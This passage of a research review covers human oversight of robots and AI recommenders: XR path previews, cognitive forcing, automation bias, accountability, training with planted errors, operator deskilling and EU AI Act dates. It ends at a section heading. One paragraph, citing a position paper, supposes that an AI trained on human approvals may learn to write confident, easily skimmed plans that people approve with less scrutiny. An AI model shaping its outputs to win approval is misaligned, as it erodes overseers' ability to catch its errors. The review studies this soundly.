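*Human Attitudes in Robotic Path Programming* (Escallada et al., 2025) compared how much control people felt with how well they performed. Twenty-one people, most with a background in computing or robotics, taught a robot arm to follow a circuit drawn on a table. In the manual version, they pulled the arm along the route and it then repeated the movement. In the XR versions, they traced the route in the air while a virtual robot followed the line in their headset. The real arm copied the tracing at the same speed or five times more slowly. Because participants created the paths themselves, the study did not test whether they would catch bad AI advice.

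The first circuit was flat, the second had obstacles, and the third also had bridges and a cube that the robot had to push off a platform. Each person tried all three methods in random order.

| Averages | Manual | XR, full speed | XR, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds, flat circuit | 90 | 46 | 84 |
| Seconds, obstacles | 86 | 82 | 136 |
| Seconds, obstacles and bridges | 98 | 76 | 149 |
| Errors, obstacles | 0.62 | 2.29 | 1.67 |
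| Errors, obstacles and bridges | 0.71 | 2.33 | 2.14 |

On the two harder circuits, people made more than three times as many errors with full-speed XR as by hand. According to the abstract, the slow version reduced errors, but the difference between the two speeds was not significant. A slower robot gives people more time to react but can't correct a path they have already traced badly.

Trust and the sense of agency did not differ significantly between the three methods. Fifteen of the 21 participants ranked full-speed XR best, although participants made more errors with it. Fifteen ranked the manual method worst, often because pulling the arm was hard work.

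These ratings are rough because the researchers measured agency with two questions and trust with three, and the answers to the trust questions were not very consistent (Cronbach's alpha = 0.58). With 21 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a small drop in how much control people felt. The rise in errors was large enough to detect.

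The errors occurred most often because the headset lost track of the participant's hand. The system also had a scale error of about 2%, which moves a point one metre away by 2 cm, and a further safety offset. At some places, the real arm touched an obstacle even though the participant had traced the route correctly. These causes help explain the mismatch, because participants could judge their own hand movements correctly and still be wrong about what the robot would do. An operator who carefully inspected an AI's plan in a preview with the same fault could still approve a plan that leads to a collision.

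### Proposals for changing and approving plans

A worker wearing a headset still has other tasks to do. The position paper *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (Grubert, Dudley and colleagues, July 2026) considers this problem but reports no experiment. In one of its scenarios, a worker and a robot assemble a product together but on separate steps, and the worker only glances at the robot now and then. The robot may bring the wrong part, arrive too early, block the next work area or continue with a plan that no longer fits.

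The paper proposes that XR should let people intervene in a robot's plan as well as see it. The worker could pause the robot, give it a different target or push the drawn path away from their hands. The headset could fade the parts of a path that depend on poor sensing, and ask for new approval when the scene changes. The headset would also show what the worker is approving, such as a whole path, one point of contact or a limited period. Approving the next five seconds of movement commits a worker to less than approving "finish the housing".

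These features would address some of what previews leave out, but they would also demand more attention from a worker who has little to spare. If the robot often asked for approval, the worker could start approving plans without checking them. Grubert and colleagues acknowledge that informing people can conflict with the need to avoid overloading them. They suggest testing this by showing people plans that are physically possible but unsuitable or out of date, and measuring how many they notice and how quickly. They also call for long studies, because users may pay attention to the warnings at first but later ignore them or trust the system too much.

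Piumsomboon (2026) warns in *Self++* that XR can influence both the evidence people see and the actions they take, so helpful assistance may gradually lead to over-reliance and "blurred responsibility". At the gearbox bench, the same computer might outline the bracket and draw the arm's path towards it. The two could match even if the computer has made a mistake, so the worker still needs to look at the bracket itself.

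*Self++* is a design framework, not an experiment. It recommends that systems show their intentions and uncertainty, adapt their help to the user's skill, and let the user accept, contest or override what they do. One of its nine roles for AI is an "Agentic Worker", which proposes an action, waits for approval and allows the user to reverse it. Piumsomboon's example is an air traffic manager who can withdraw any clearance before the system transmits it. A robot operator can likewise cancel a plan before the arm moves, but often can't undo what the arm has done.

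Gradually removing assistance as workers gain skill may help them learn, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts become complacent too. Experienced workers who no longer see previews would lose a chance to catch a rare bad plan, while those who see them all day may stop looking. To compare the two risks, researchers could plant a bad plan after several weeks of good ones and count how many workers stop the robot with and without the preview.

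## Asking operators to judge before they accept

An operator can approve a previewed movement without looking at it closely. Some interfaces try to prevent this by making the operator answer a question, wait, or ask for help before any advice appears. Operators who have already formed a view should then be able to compare the advice with it.

### Judging the situation before the plan

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked online participants to decide whether a probe should land on Mars. A program that they knew as the AI Mission Computer made recommendations, which the researchers had scripted. The full procedure for each decision had five steps:

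1. The participant looked at the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. They judged whether it was safe to attempt a landing, and then saw the computer's answer to the same question.
2. The participant looked at six charts of the planned descent, covering matters such as speed, heating and acceleration. Shading marked the risky and dangerous values.
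3. The participant decided whether to land or abort.
4. The computer revealed its own recommendation.
5. The participant made the final decision.

One group skipped the first step, another only viewed the conditions, and a third viewed them and answered a question about each, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Within each group, some participants had to mark every chart as good, bad or maybe. The study had two phases with 90 people each, and each person made ten decisions. The computer's recommendations were always right in the first phase. In the second, they were right 60% of the time and failed in one kind of weather, which participants had to discover for themselves.

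*Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* (2024) has the same authors, phases and variables as this study. It is almost certainly the journal version, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

When the computer was always right, people who had seen the conditions made the same decision as the computer 80–95% of the time before they knew its recommendation, compared with 60–85% for people who had not seen them (p = 0.0001). After the computer revealed its recommendation, agreement was around 90% in every group, because people who had not seen the conditions often changed their minds.

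Changing one's answer to match a computer that is always right is harmless. But when the computer was unreliable, people who had not seen the conditions accepted more of its wrong recommendations (p = 0.0006). Over-reliance persisted even among the best-informed participants, who ended up agreeing with roughly 40% of the wrong recommendations although they had committed to an answer beforehand and had no time limit.

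Marking the charts did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong recommendations (p = 0.12). Knowing the situation seems to have helped more than inspecting the plan closely. At the gearbox bench, a headset could therefore prompt the operator to check whether the fixture is clear before displaying the arm's path.

The study can't show whether answering first helps, because every group answered before seeing the recommendation. It also doesn't separate the benefit of judging the conditions from the benefit of extra information, because people who completed the first step received a reliable hint that the others did not. The computer's answer about the conditions was always correct, even when its landing recommendation was wrong.

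The measure of situation awareness is also weak. Srivastava and colleagues counted how often the participant and the computer agreed before the recommendation appeared, and treated 60% agreement as ideal when the computer was right 60% of the time. But someone who agreed with four of six right recommendations and two of four wrong ones would also reach 60%. They write in the abstract that the technique accurately calibrated trust, but seeing the conditions had no significant effect on trust ratings in the second phase (p = 0.48) and made the task more demanding.

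*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) compared showing people the task context with explaining the algorithm to them. Both led to the same level of agreement on final decisions and raised mental demand equally, but people who saw the context over-relied on the AI less and better identified its errors.

### Cognitive forcing

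*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they think a problem through instead of relying on a quick rule of thumb. Doctors have used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, the best-known test with AI advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

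Three designs forced people to think. In the first, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise their answer. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Some participants also worked without AI.

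| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | no AI | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | no AI | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often, from 1 to 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

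Forcing significantly reduced over-reliance (p = 0.003), but people still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI at all. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which one a designer should choose.

Forcing hardly changed overall accuracy, because losses on right suggestions offset most of the gains on wrong ones. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if its explanation appeared at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. If the same changes held for an AI that was wrong only 1% of the time, forcing would lose about 26 correct answers for each one it gained. It would then be worthwhile only where following bad advice does more than 26 times as much harm as failing to use good advice. That may well be the case for a cobot moving near someone's hands, but it would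 not be for one fetching screws.

The forcing designs lowered user ratings less than summaries of the experiment suggest. People found them significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and preference were not significant, and ratings of difficulty were almost identical (2.84 with forcing and 2.86 without). The main evidence for a trade-off is a correlation, in which people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong. As with RoboLeader's usability ratings, how much users like an interface is a poor guide to whether to choose it.

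Buçinca and colleagues also compared the benefit for people with high and low *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. The full task required both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the suggestion was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on this task from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition (p = 0.002), and from 3% to 6% among the others, which was not significant. But on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by a similar amount, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The gap between the groups may therefore depend on how hard the task is.

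### What later studies found

More recent results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy mental effort. This matters for robotics because an employer can't assume that everyone on a production line enjoys mental effort, especially near the end of a shift.

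*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested a gentler method, which gave people only part of an explanation so that they had to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but *AI Watchdog* reports that complete explanations reduced it further.

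This seems to contradict the meal experiment, in which people who saw full explanations did badly. The explanations may have differed in how easy they were to check. Someone who sees a complete path can add up its length, but an explanation of a replacement for the rice doesn't reveal that the AI has overlooked the potatoes. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (2023) argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. In its five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

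*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies forcing to an AI writing assistant's plans, warns that too much disruption can add mental load and reduce performance and trust. Another option is to let workers edit the plan. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which users were better at checking and steering an AI's data analysis when they could edit its subgoals and assumptions. A robot's plan could likewise list "the fixture is empty" as an assumption that the worker can delete.

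### Why explanations often fail

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total and concluded that explanations often make AI more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. One reason is that people may take the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence and not examine its content. Another is that people can use an explanation as a shortcut. In one study in the review, radiologists saw heatmaps showing which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

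Complex explanations also added to people's mental load, while very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. Offering several kinds of explanation did not help people detect errors. RoboLeader's short reasons did help in the first convoy experiment, where participants could compare each reason with a message from the commander.

The review also describes a study of people judging a defendant's guilt, in which those who saw the AI's assessment first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong than those who judged first. But research with radiologists and cardiologists found problems with both orders. Seeing the AI's answer first improved diagnoses on average but also made doctors more likely to repeat its mistakes. Answering first led some doctors to cling to their own judgement when the AI disagreed, and others to trust the AI too much in later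 cases after it had agreed with them.

In an experiment with 40 people, participants relied more on the AI's answer when they had less time for the final decision. Having more time to study the problem beforehand encouraged them to trust their own answer. A hurried first answer may therefore do little to protect against relying too much on the AI.

Romeo and Conti recommend designs that encourage people to verify advice for themselves, and note that extra detail can overwhelm people doing demanding tasks. They treat complacency and automation bias as interchangeable, so their conclusions don't show whether a remedy makes people look more often or think harder about what they see. Few of the experiments involved moving objects.

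### Being answerable for the result

An employer can change what the operator is accountable for instead of changing the interface. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows how large the problem can be without such a measure. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Participants knew that the aid could fail and their other instruments were always accurate.

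Students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (89 out of 100, against 84 without it). But on average they overlooked 2.4 of the six events that the aid missed, while students without it overlooked only 0.2 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Trusting the aid too much doesn't explain these errors, because students underestimated how often its instructions were right, guessing 82% on average when the true figure was 94%.

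Burdick, Skitka and colleagues reported less bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick examined this more closely with a similar flight task in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). People who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Holding people accountable for their response speed or target tracking did not reduce these errors.

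This distinction matters in a factory, where managers can measure speed much more easily than good judgement. Holding a worker accountable for every late gearbox gives them a reason to accept the headset's prompts quickly. To encourage checking, a supervisor would have to ask about the decisions themselves, including correct refusals that delayed the work.

Professionals may respond differently from students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only afterwards, and it does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since a conscientious pilot might both feel accountable and check more.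 Professional pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instruction adds little.

Later experiments are no more uniform:

| Study | People and task | Effect of accountability |
|---|---|---|
| *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* | 52 students identifying targets in simulated combat | Removed the extra errors that people made with a 60% reliable aid, compared with an 80% reliable one |
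| *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* | 40 people managing resources with an AI agent | Those who expected to justify their strategy took more time and shared more with the agent |
| Kupfer and colleagues (2023), as reported by Romeo and Conti | 93 people choosing job candidates | Emphasising responsibility did not make people check more, but telling them that the AI could be wrong did |

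Romeo and Conti conclude from the last of these that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. This conclusion is too strong, because they searched only for studies published since 2015 and so missed earlier experiments in which accountability worked. Reminding people that they are responsible may also have less effect than telling them they will have to explain their decisions.

In this research, these experiments come closest to testing whether people check more when consequences matter to them, but the participants faced an awkward conversation with an experimenter rather than an injury to a colleague. The experiments support Schwartz's idea that a sense of responsibility affects behaviour, but they don't show whether operators would refuse more bad advice if they knew whom a movement could hurt. Accountability also can't help an operator who has no way to check, such as a surgeon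 whose instrument has passed behind bone.

### Accuracy against control

Operators also need to be able to correct what the machine has done. In *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better*, Roy, Zhang and Vogel (2019) had 750 people play an online game. The textbook *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) describes the game as a task with a simulated crane. When the automation left the job imperfect, players could try the automation again or finish by hand. The researchers varied how accurate the automation was and how easily players could adjust the result.

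When the manual controls were good, people stayed equally satisfied even if the automation was very inaccurate. Overall, they strongly preferred manual control, even though it was much slower and even when the controls were very poor. This suggests that people don't always take the easier option. Good controls might also be a safeguard, since an operator who can easily move a load by hand has less reason to accept a bad placement.

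If good controls keep operators satisfied with an inaccurate recommender, the factory won't learn of its faults from their complaints. A strong preference for manual work is a form of under-reliance when the machine is right, and it wastes time that matters in a factory but not in an online game. The crane in the game carried no real load, so a player who corrected an error late lost only time.

### Forcing a judgement around a moving robot

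In nearly all of these experiments, the task did not change while people thought. The same can be true before a robot starts moving. The headset could prompt the worker to indicate where the next part belongs, then display the arm's planned path for comparison. If the two differ, either the worker or the planner has missed something, and the mismatch appears before the arm moves.

The question operators answer before accepting a recommendation should be about its physical result. They can answer "Do you approve?" out of habit, but they have to look around the bench to answer "Who is within reach of the arm?" Workers may still learn to give a routine answer after a few hundred safe movements, and a 15-minute online experiment is too short to measure how soon that happens.

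Time limits how often a factory could ask operators to judge before they accept. A 30-second delay before each of 200 prompts would take up 100 minutes of a shift. It would make more sense to require this judgement only for movements that could injure someone or that rely on poor sensing. The system, rather than the operator, should select those movements, because vehicle operators in a study by Tatasciore and colleagues did not ask for more information when decisions became riskier.

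Once the arm is moving, requiring the operator to make a judgement can create a hazard. At 0.25 metres per second, the slow speed in the headset safety experiment, an arm travels 1.25 metres in the five seconds a worker takes to answer. The question also draws the worker's eyes away from the arm. Stopping the arm first solves this in many jobs, but not if the robot is holding a heavy housing above someone's hands or a surgeon is trying to control bleeding. Those situations need an automatic safety response or a plan the operator judged in advance.

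What the machine does when the operator doesn't answer is equally important. In the ten levels of automation listed by Hornbæk and colleagues, a machine at level 5 acts only if the person approves, while a machine at level 6 gives the person a set time to object and acts if they don't. If a distracted worker fails to respond, a robot at level 5 stays still, but one at level 6 starts moving. Forcing operators to make a judgement therefore protects people only if the robot doesn't act without their approval.

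Force guidance presents a different difficulty because the operator feels the advice as a push from the handle. A designer could withhold the guiding force until the operator has chosen a target or begun to move towards it, much as the forcing designs withheld the AI's suggestion. The operator would then feel a disagreement as resistance to a movement they had already chosen. That might make wrong guidance easier to recognise, if the force stayed weak enough for the operator to continue. None of these studies tried delaying the force in this way.

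## Training operators to expect errors

Asking operators to judge for themselves helps only if they can tell bad advice from good, and operators whose machine is nearly always right get little practice at this. Training can provide that practice. An instructor can warn trainees that the machine will sometimes be wrong, or let them work with one that makes mistakes.

Bahner, Hueper and Manzey compared these two methods in 2008 with 24 people. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within limits. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, a decision aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers told everyone that the aid could fail, but only half saw it give false diagnoses during training.

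The simulation let the researchers measure how thoroughly participants checked the aid's diagnoses. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, then appeared for ten seconds. For each fault, the researchers calculated what share of the readings needed for a full check the participant opened before accepting the diagnosis, from 0 for none to 1 for all. This measure can detect people who skip checks even while the aid is still right.

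Trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked significantly more than those who had only heard the warning. The findings on commission errors, in which people follow a false diagnosis, were less clear. People who made these errors tended to check least, but skipping checks did not always lead to an error. The researchers reported that the training reduced complacency but did not report that it reduced commission errors, and they cautioned that it might not remove the risk completely. With 24 participants, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference in errors.

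### Why one kind of failure may not prepare people for another

Trainees who had seen false diagnoses did not check the readings any more often while the aid reported no fault. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey therefore tested training with missed faults. For one group, the aid missed two of the ten training faults, but every diagnosis it gave was right. The other group was only told that failures could occur. In the 100-minute test, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

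| Test results | Warned only | Had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The percentages for the first missed fault match 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11, so they seem to leave out two of the 23 participants in the analysis. The difference is still large. People who had experienced missed alarms learned to watch the system when the aid was silent.

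It did not teach them to check the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed, and 74% of all participants followed the false diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. The aid had already missed two faults in the test before it gave the false diagnosis, so the warned group had also experienced missed alarms. The checking scores are better evidence than the errors because they come from the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test.

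The trainees behaved reasonably, because the diagnoses had always been right in training and they had learned which part of the aid to doubt and which to rely on. The training was weak because it showed them only one of the ways the aid could fail. At the gearbox bench, a worker who has practised with wrong green outlines may start checking outlines but still overlook a cracked bracket that the headset doesn't flag, or follow a handle that pushes towards the wrong fixture.

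The warned group improved sharply between the first missed fault and the second, so they may have learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the others learned from the training. That first failure is harmless in a simulator, but beside a real robot arm it might injure someone before the worker has learned anything from it.

### How long the lesson lasts

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students with the same kind of task. All first learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test. Half then received a false diagnosis at the start of the main session. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final false one.

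| Followed the final false diagnosis | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The overall difference was significant (p < 0.03), though an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.05. Nearly all of the difference comes from the shorter session. After 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, the groups differed by one person. The samples are too small to show that the benefit had faded, but the results give little reason to assume that one early failure protects people for a whole shift.

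The early failure had a more lasting effect on checking. In the longer sessions, people who had experienced it opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this gap did not shrink significantly. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed high. A recovery of trust after a failure, as in the cobot experiments, therefore does not necessarily mean that people have stopped checking.

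Eleven people followed the final false diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. The fifth person knew the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway. An instructor who looked only at a record of clicks or eye movements would have passed all five. Asking trainees what the readings were would reveal more.

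*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. These experiments are consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". They suggest that exposing trainees to automation failures can reduce the risk, mainly for the kinds of failure they have experienced.

### Learning to operate a demolition robot in VR

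In robotics, two papers compare VR training with a conventional course. Adami, Rodrigues and Woods examined knowledge, skills and safety behaviour. *Impact of VR-Based Training on Human–Robot Interaction for Remote Operating Construction Robots* (Adami, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) examined trust, confidence, mental workload and situation awareness. Both report on 50 construction workers and the same type of robot. They appear to describe a single experiment, so they should not count as independent evidence.

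The robot breaks up concrete with a hammer on a long arm while its operator stands at a distance with a control unit. Twenty-five workers trained for about two hours on a virtual building site, using a headset, a treadmill for walking and the robot's real control unit. They practised stopping the robot when a virtual colleague entered the danger zone, and the virtual robot tipped over if they drove it with the arm stretched out. The other 25 trained for two hours on the real robot with an experienced trainer, in groups of about six. All 50 then had to start the real robot, drive it to a mock concrete block, position the arm, reverse and shut down.

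The VR group gained significantly more knowledge and did better on operating skills and safety behaviour. It also had better situation awareness, which the researchers measured with questions adapted from SAGAT while workers drove the real robot. The skills workers practised on a virtual robot therefore seem to have carried over to the real one.

The VR trainees' better results may not be due to the headset alone. They took a test after each of seven modules and could repeat a module if they failed, while the conventional course had no tests. They also each had a virtual robot to themselves, whereas the conventional trainees shared one machine. More individual practice and a test after each lesson might have improved the conventional course as well. A trainer also rated the workers' skills and safety behaviour. If this trainer also taught the conventional course, he knew which workers he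 had trained.

The robot gave no AI recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether VR training helps people reject bad advice. It is relevant to oversight because the training lets people see the results of their own mistakes. This is close to the physical part of awareness of consequences, and a trainer could not safely demonstrate it by tipping over a real robot.

### Was the extra trust warranted?

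Trust in the robot also rose more in the VR group. Workers rated 21 statements such as "The robot is reliable" from 1 to 5, before and after training. But both groups learned about the same model of robot, and its reliability did not depend on how they trained.

Some of the extra trust may have been justified. The first VR module showed how far each part of the robot could move, and a worker who knows the arm's reach has good reason to feel safer outside it. The VR group's better operating skills also gave them reason to be more confident in themselves. However, the two statements meant to measure confidence in their own ability were "I am confident in the robot" and "I feel confident around the robot", which could just as well measure trust in the robot.

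The researchers treated higher trust as a benefit because it could help workers accept robots. Effective oversight, however, depends on trust being calibrated to the robot's reliability. A VR course could test this by giving some trainees a robot that responds late or drifts to one side. If their trust rose as much as the other trainees' did, the course would be increasing trust regardless of the robot's reliability.

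### When the overseer no longer does the work

Even good training may wear off if operators stop practising the work themselves. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that when an operator has to take over from automation, something has usually gone wrong already. The operator then needs more skill than usual.

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that AI may make this problem worse. Unused skills decline, and cognitive skills tend to decline more than physical ones. AI assistants take over part of the thinking, but the user still performs the task well, so the loss goes unnoticed until the assistant fails or is unavailable. Learners could be worse off than experts because they may never acquire the skill.

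Casner and colleagues tested pilots who had learned to fly by hand but had spent most of their careers with a high level of automation. The pilots' handling of the controls was rusty but largely intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, remembering the next steps and recognising failed instruments. Those are the skills an overseer needs. An assembly worker might similarly still fasten bolts well but lose track of which step comes next.

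The laboratory study *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also found that people had difficulty returning to manual work after using the most highly automated aid.

Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affected their users' skills. Some has since appeared, mostly in medicine. Vaishya and Vaish (2026) write in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* that doctors performing colonoscopies found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, less often when they returned to working alone after a period with AI. This decline was measured in real practice, but a before-and-after comparison can also reflect changes in patients or workload. There is less evidence for surgery. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible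 that AI erodes heart surgeons' manual skills but say nobody has established this yet.

These findings concern how well people work alone, which is a slightly different skill from judging a machine's advice. For example, a retired surgeon with unsteady hands might still recognise a bad incision. To test whether skill loss harms oversight, researchers would have to show people wrong recommendations before and after months of assisted work and compare how many they accept each time.

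### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human involvement. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent get less practice at weighing evidence, yet they have to judge its plans, actions and reports, often faster than they can read them. After many requests for approval, they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

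The paper also describes a feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of success and train the system on it, the system may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which people then approve with even less scrutiny. Something similar could happen with robots. Jiang and colleagues retrained a robot arm on operators' corrections. If an operator had stopped watching, the arm would have had no corrections to learn from when it made a mistake.

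This is a position paper, so it reports no experiment, and much of its evidence comes from programming, chatbots and writing. It cites a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, but that tells us little about whether someone would notice a bad path for a robot arm. Most of the evidence is also about using AI, not overseeing it. The paper considers use and oversight together because an agent's user is usually also its overseer. That is true of a surgeon with an overlay, but not of a supervisor who watches six cobots and has never assembled a gearbox. Such a supervisor never had assembly skills, which may be worse than losing them.

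Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't be expected to adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because authorising an agent's actions is different from evaluating search results, and because agents are changing too fast. The second reason is weaker for a cobot that does the same job for five years. But the gauge experiments suggest that people may adapt to steady automation by checking it less.

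Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The paper's reply is that people need intact judgement to use an explanation, and that no interface can fix the fatigue of a long session. It therefore proposes changes to the workplace as well as the software:

- People regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- Training covers which errors to expect and how to notice one's own fading attention.
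- Overseers take breaks and rotate between assisted and unassisted work.
- Managers plant known errors, and a person who misses them gets a break, another task or more training.
- Overseers don't benefit from approving the output, and managers don't set targets that discourage scrutiny.

Breaks, rotation and planted errors don't rely on tired people to notice that they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long people take to review the AI's work and how often they disagree with it. They acknowledge that this is a form of surveillance and that people may learn to game the measures. Review times are also ambiguous, as they were in the RoboLeader experiments. Planted errors give a clearer result. With a robot, a planted error must be unable to hurt anyone. For instance, a preview could show a bad path that the controller will refuse to execute.

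### A possible training sequence

The evidence could support training in which operators first practice without the AI, then encounter varied AI errors, and later take refreshers without the AI. However, researchers have tested some of these steps more than others, and mostly outside robotics.

| Step | Evidence from other fields | Evidence from robots or XR |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Reichenbach and colleagues required it of everyone, so its effect is unknown | VR practice improved skills with a real robot that gave no AI advice |
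| Varied planted errors | Separate process-control experiments used false diagnoses and missed alarms | Wolffgramm and colleagues planted faulty keys to measure checking, not to train people |
| Unaided refreshers | Aviation guidance and proposals for surgeons | None in the experiments described here |

Trainees at the gearbox bench would first assemble the gearbox without the headset until they could pass a test. They could later compare the machine's advice with their own idea of the right part and the right order.

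They would then practise in VR with advice that is usually right but sometimes wrong. Practice with one kind of failure seems to protect operators only against that kind, so the errors should cover everything the system does. The headset could outline the wrong bracket, fail to flag a crack or preview a path through a toolbox, and the handle could push towards the wrong fixture. Velicki and colleagues recommend that simulations for surgeons include wrong prompts, lost navigation, corrupted data and disagreement between the algorithm and what the surgeon finds.

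After each error, the instructor could ask what the trainee saw and what the robot would have done if the trainee had accepted the advice. The score should count under-reliance as well as over-reliance, because otherwise a trainee could pass by rejecting all advice. The process-control experiments reported only over-reliance.

Refresher training would repeat both the unaided work and the exercises with planted errors. The US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that pilots regularly use their manual flying skills. Vaishya and Vaish propose "AI-off" tests, in which trainee surgeons form their own plan before they see the AI's, then explain what the AI added and where it might be wrong. These tests combine a refresher with practice in judging a recommendation before accepting it.

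Nobody yet knows how often robot operators would need refresher training. The process-control experiments followed people for a few hours at most, while the pilots' skills had declined over their careers. A factory could start to measure this by planting harmless errors one week, one month and six months after training, including a kind of error the training did not cover.

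## What the law asks of human overseers

Employers who train people to catch AI errors mostly do so by choice, but the European Union plans to make some of this compulsory. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign that oversight to competent people. Neither article applied yet in December 2026, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed both when technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

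| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | From 20 January 2027, replacing a directive of 2006 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as managing workers | From 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
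| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

Article 14 will apply later to some products. For example, if a company starts selling a surgical robot before August 2028, it can keep selling new units of the same model without meeting the article's requirements until it significantly changes the design.

### The five abilities in Article 14

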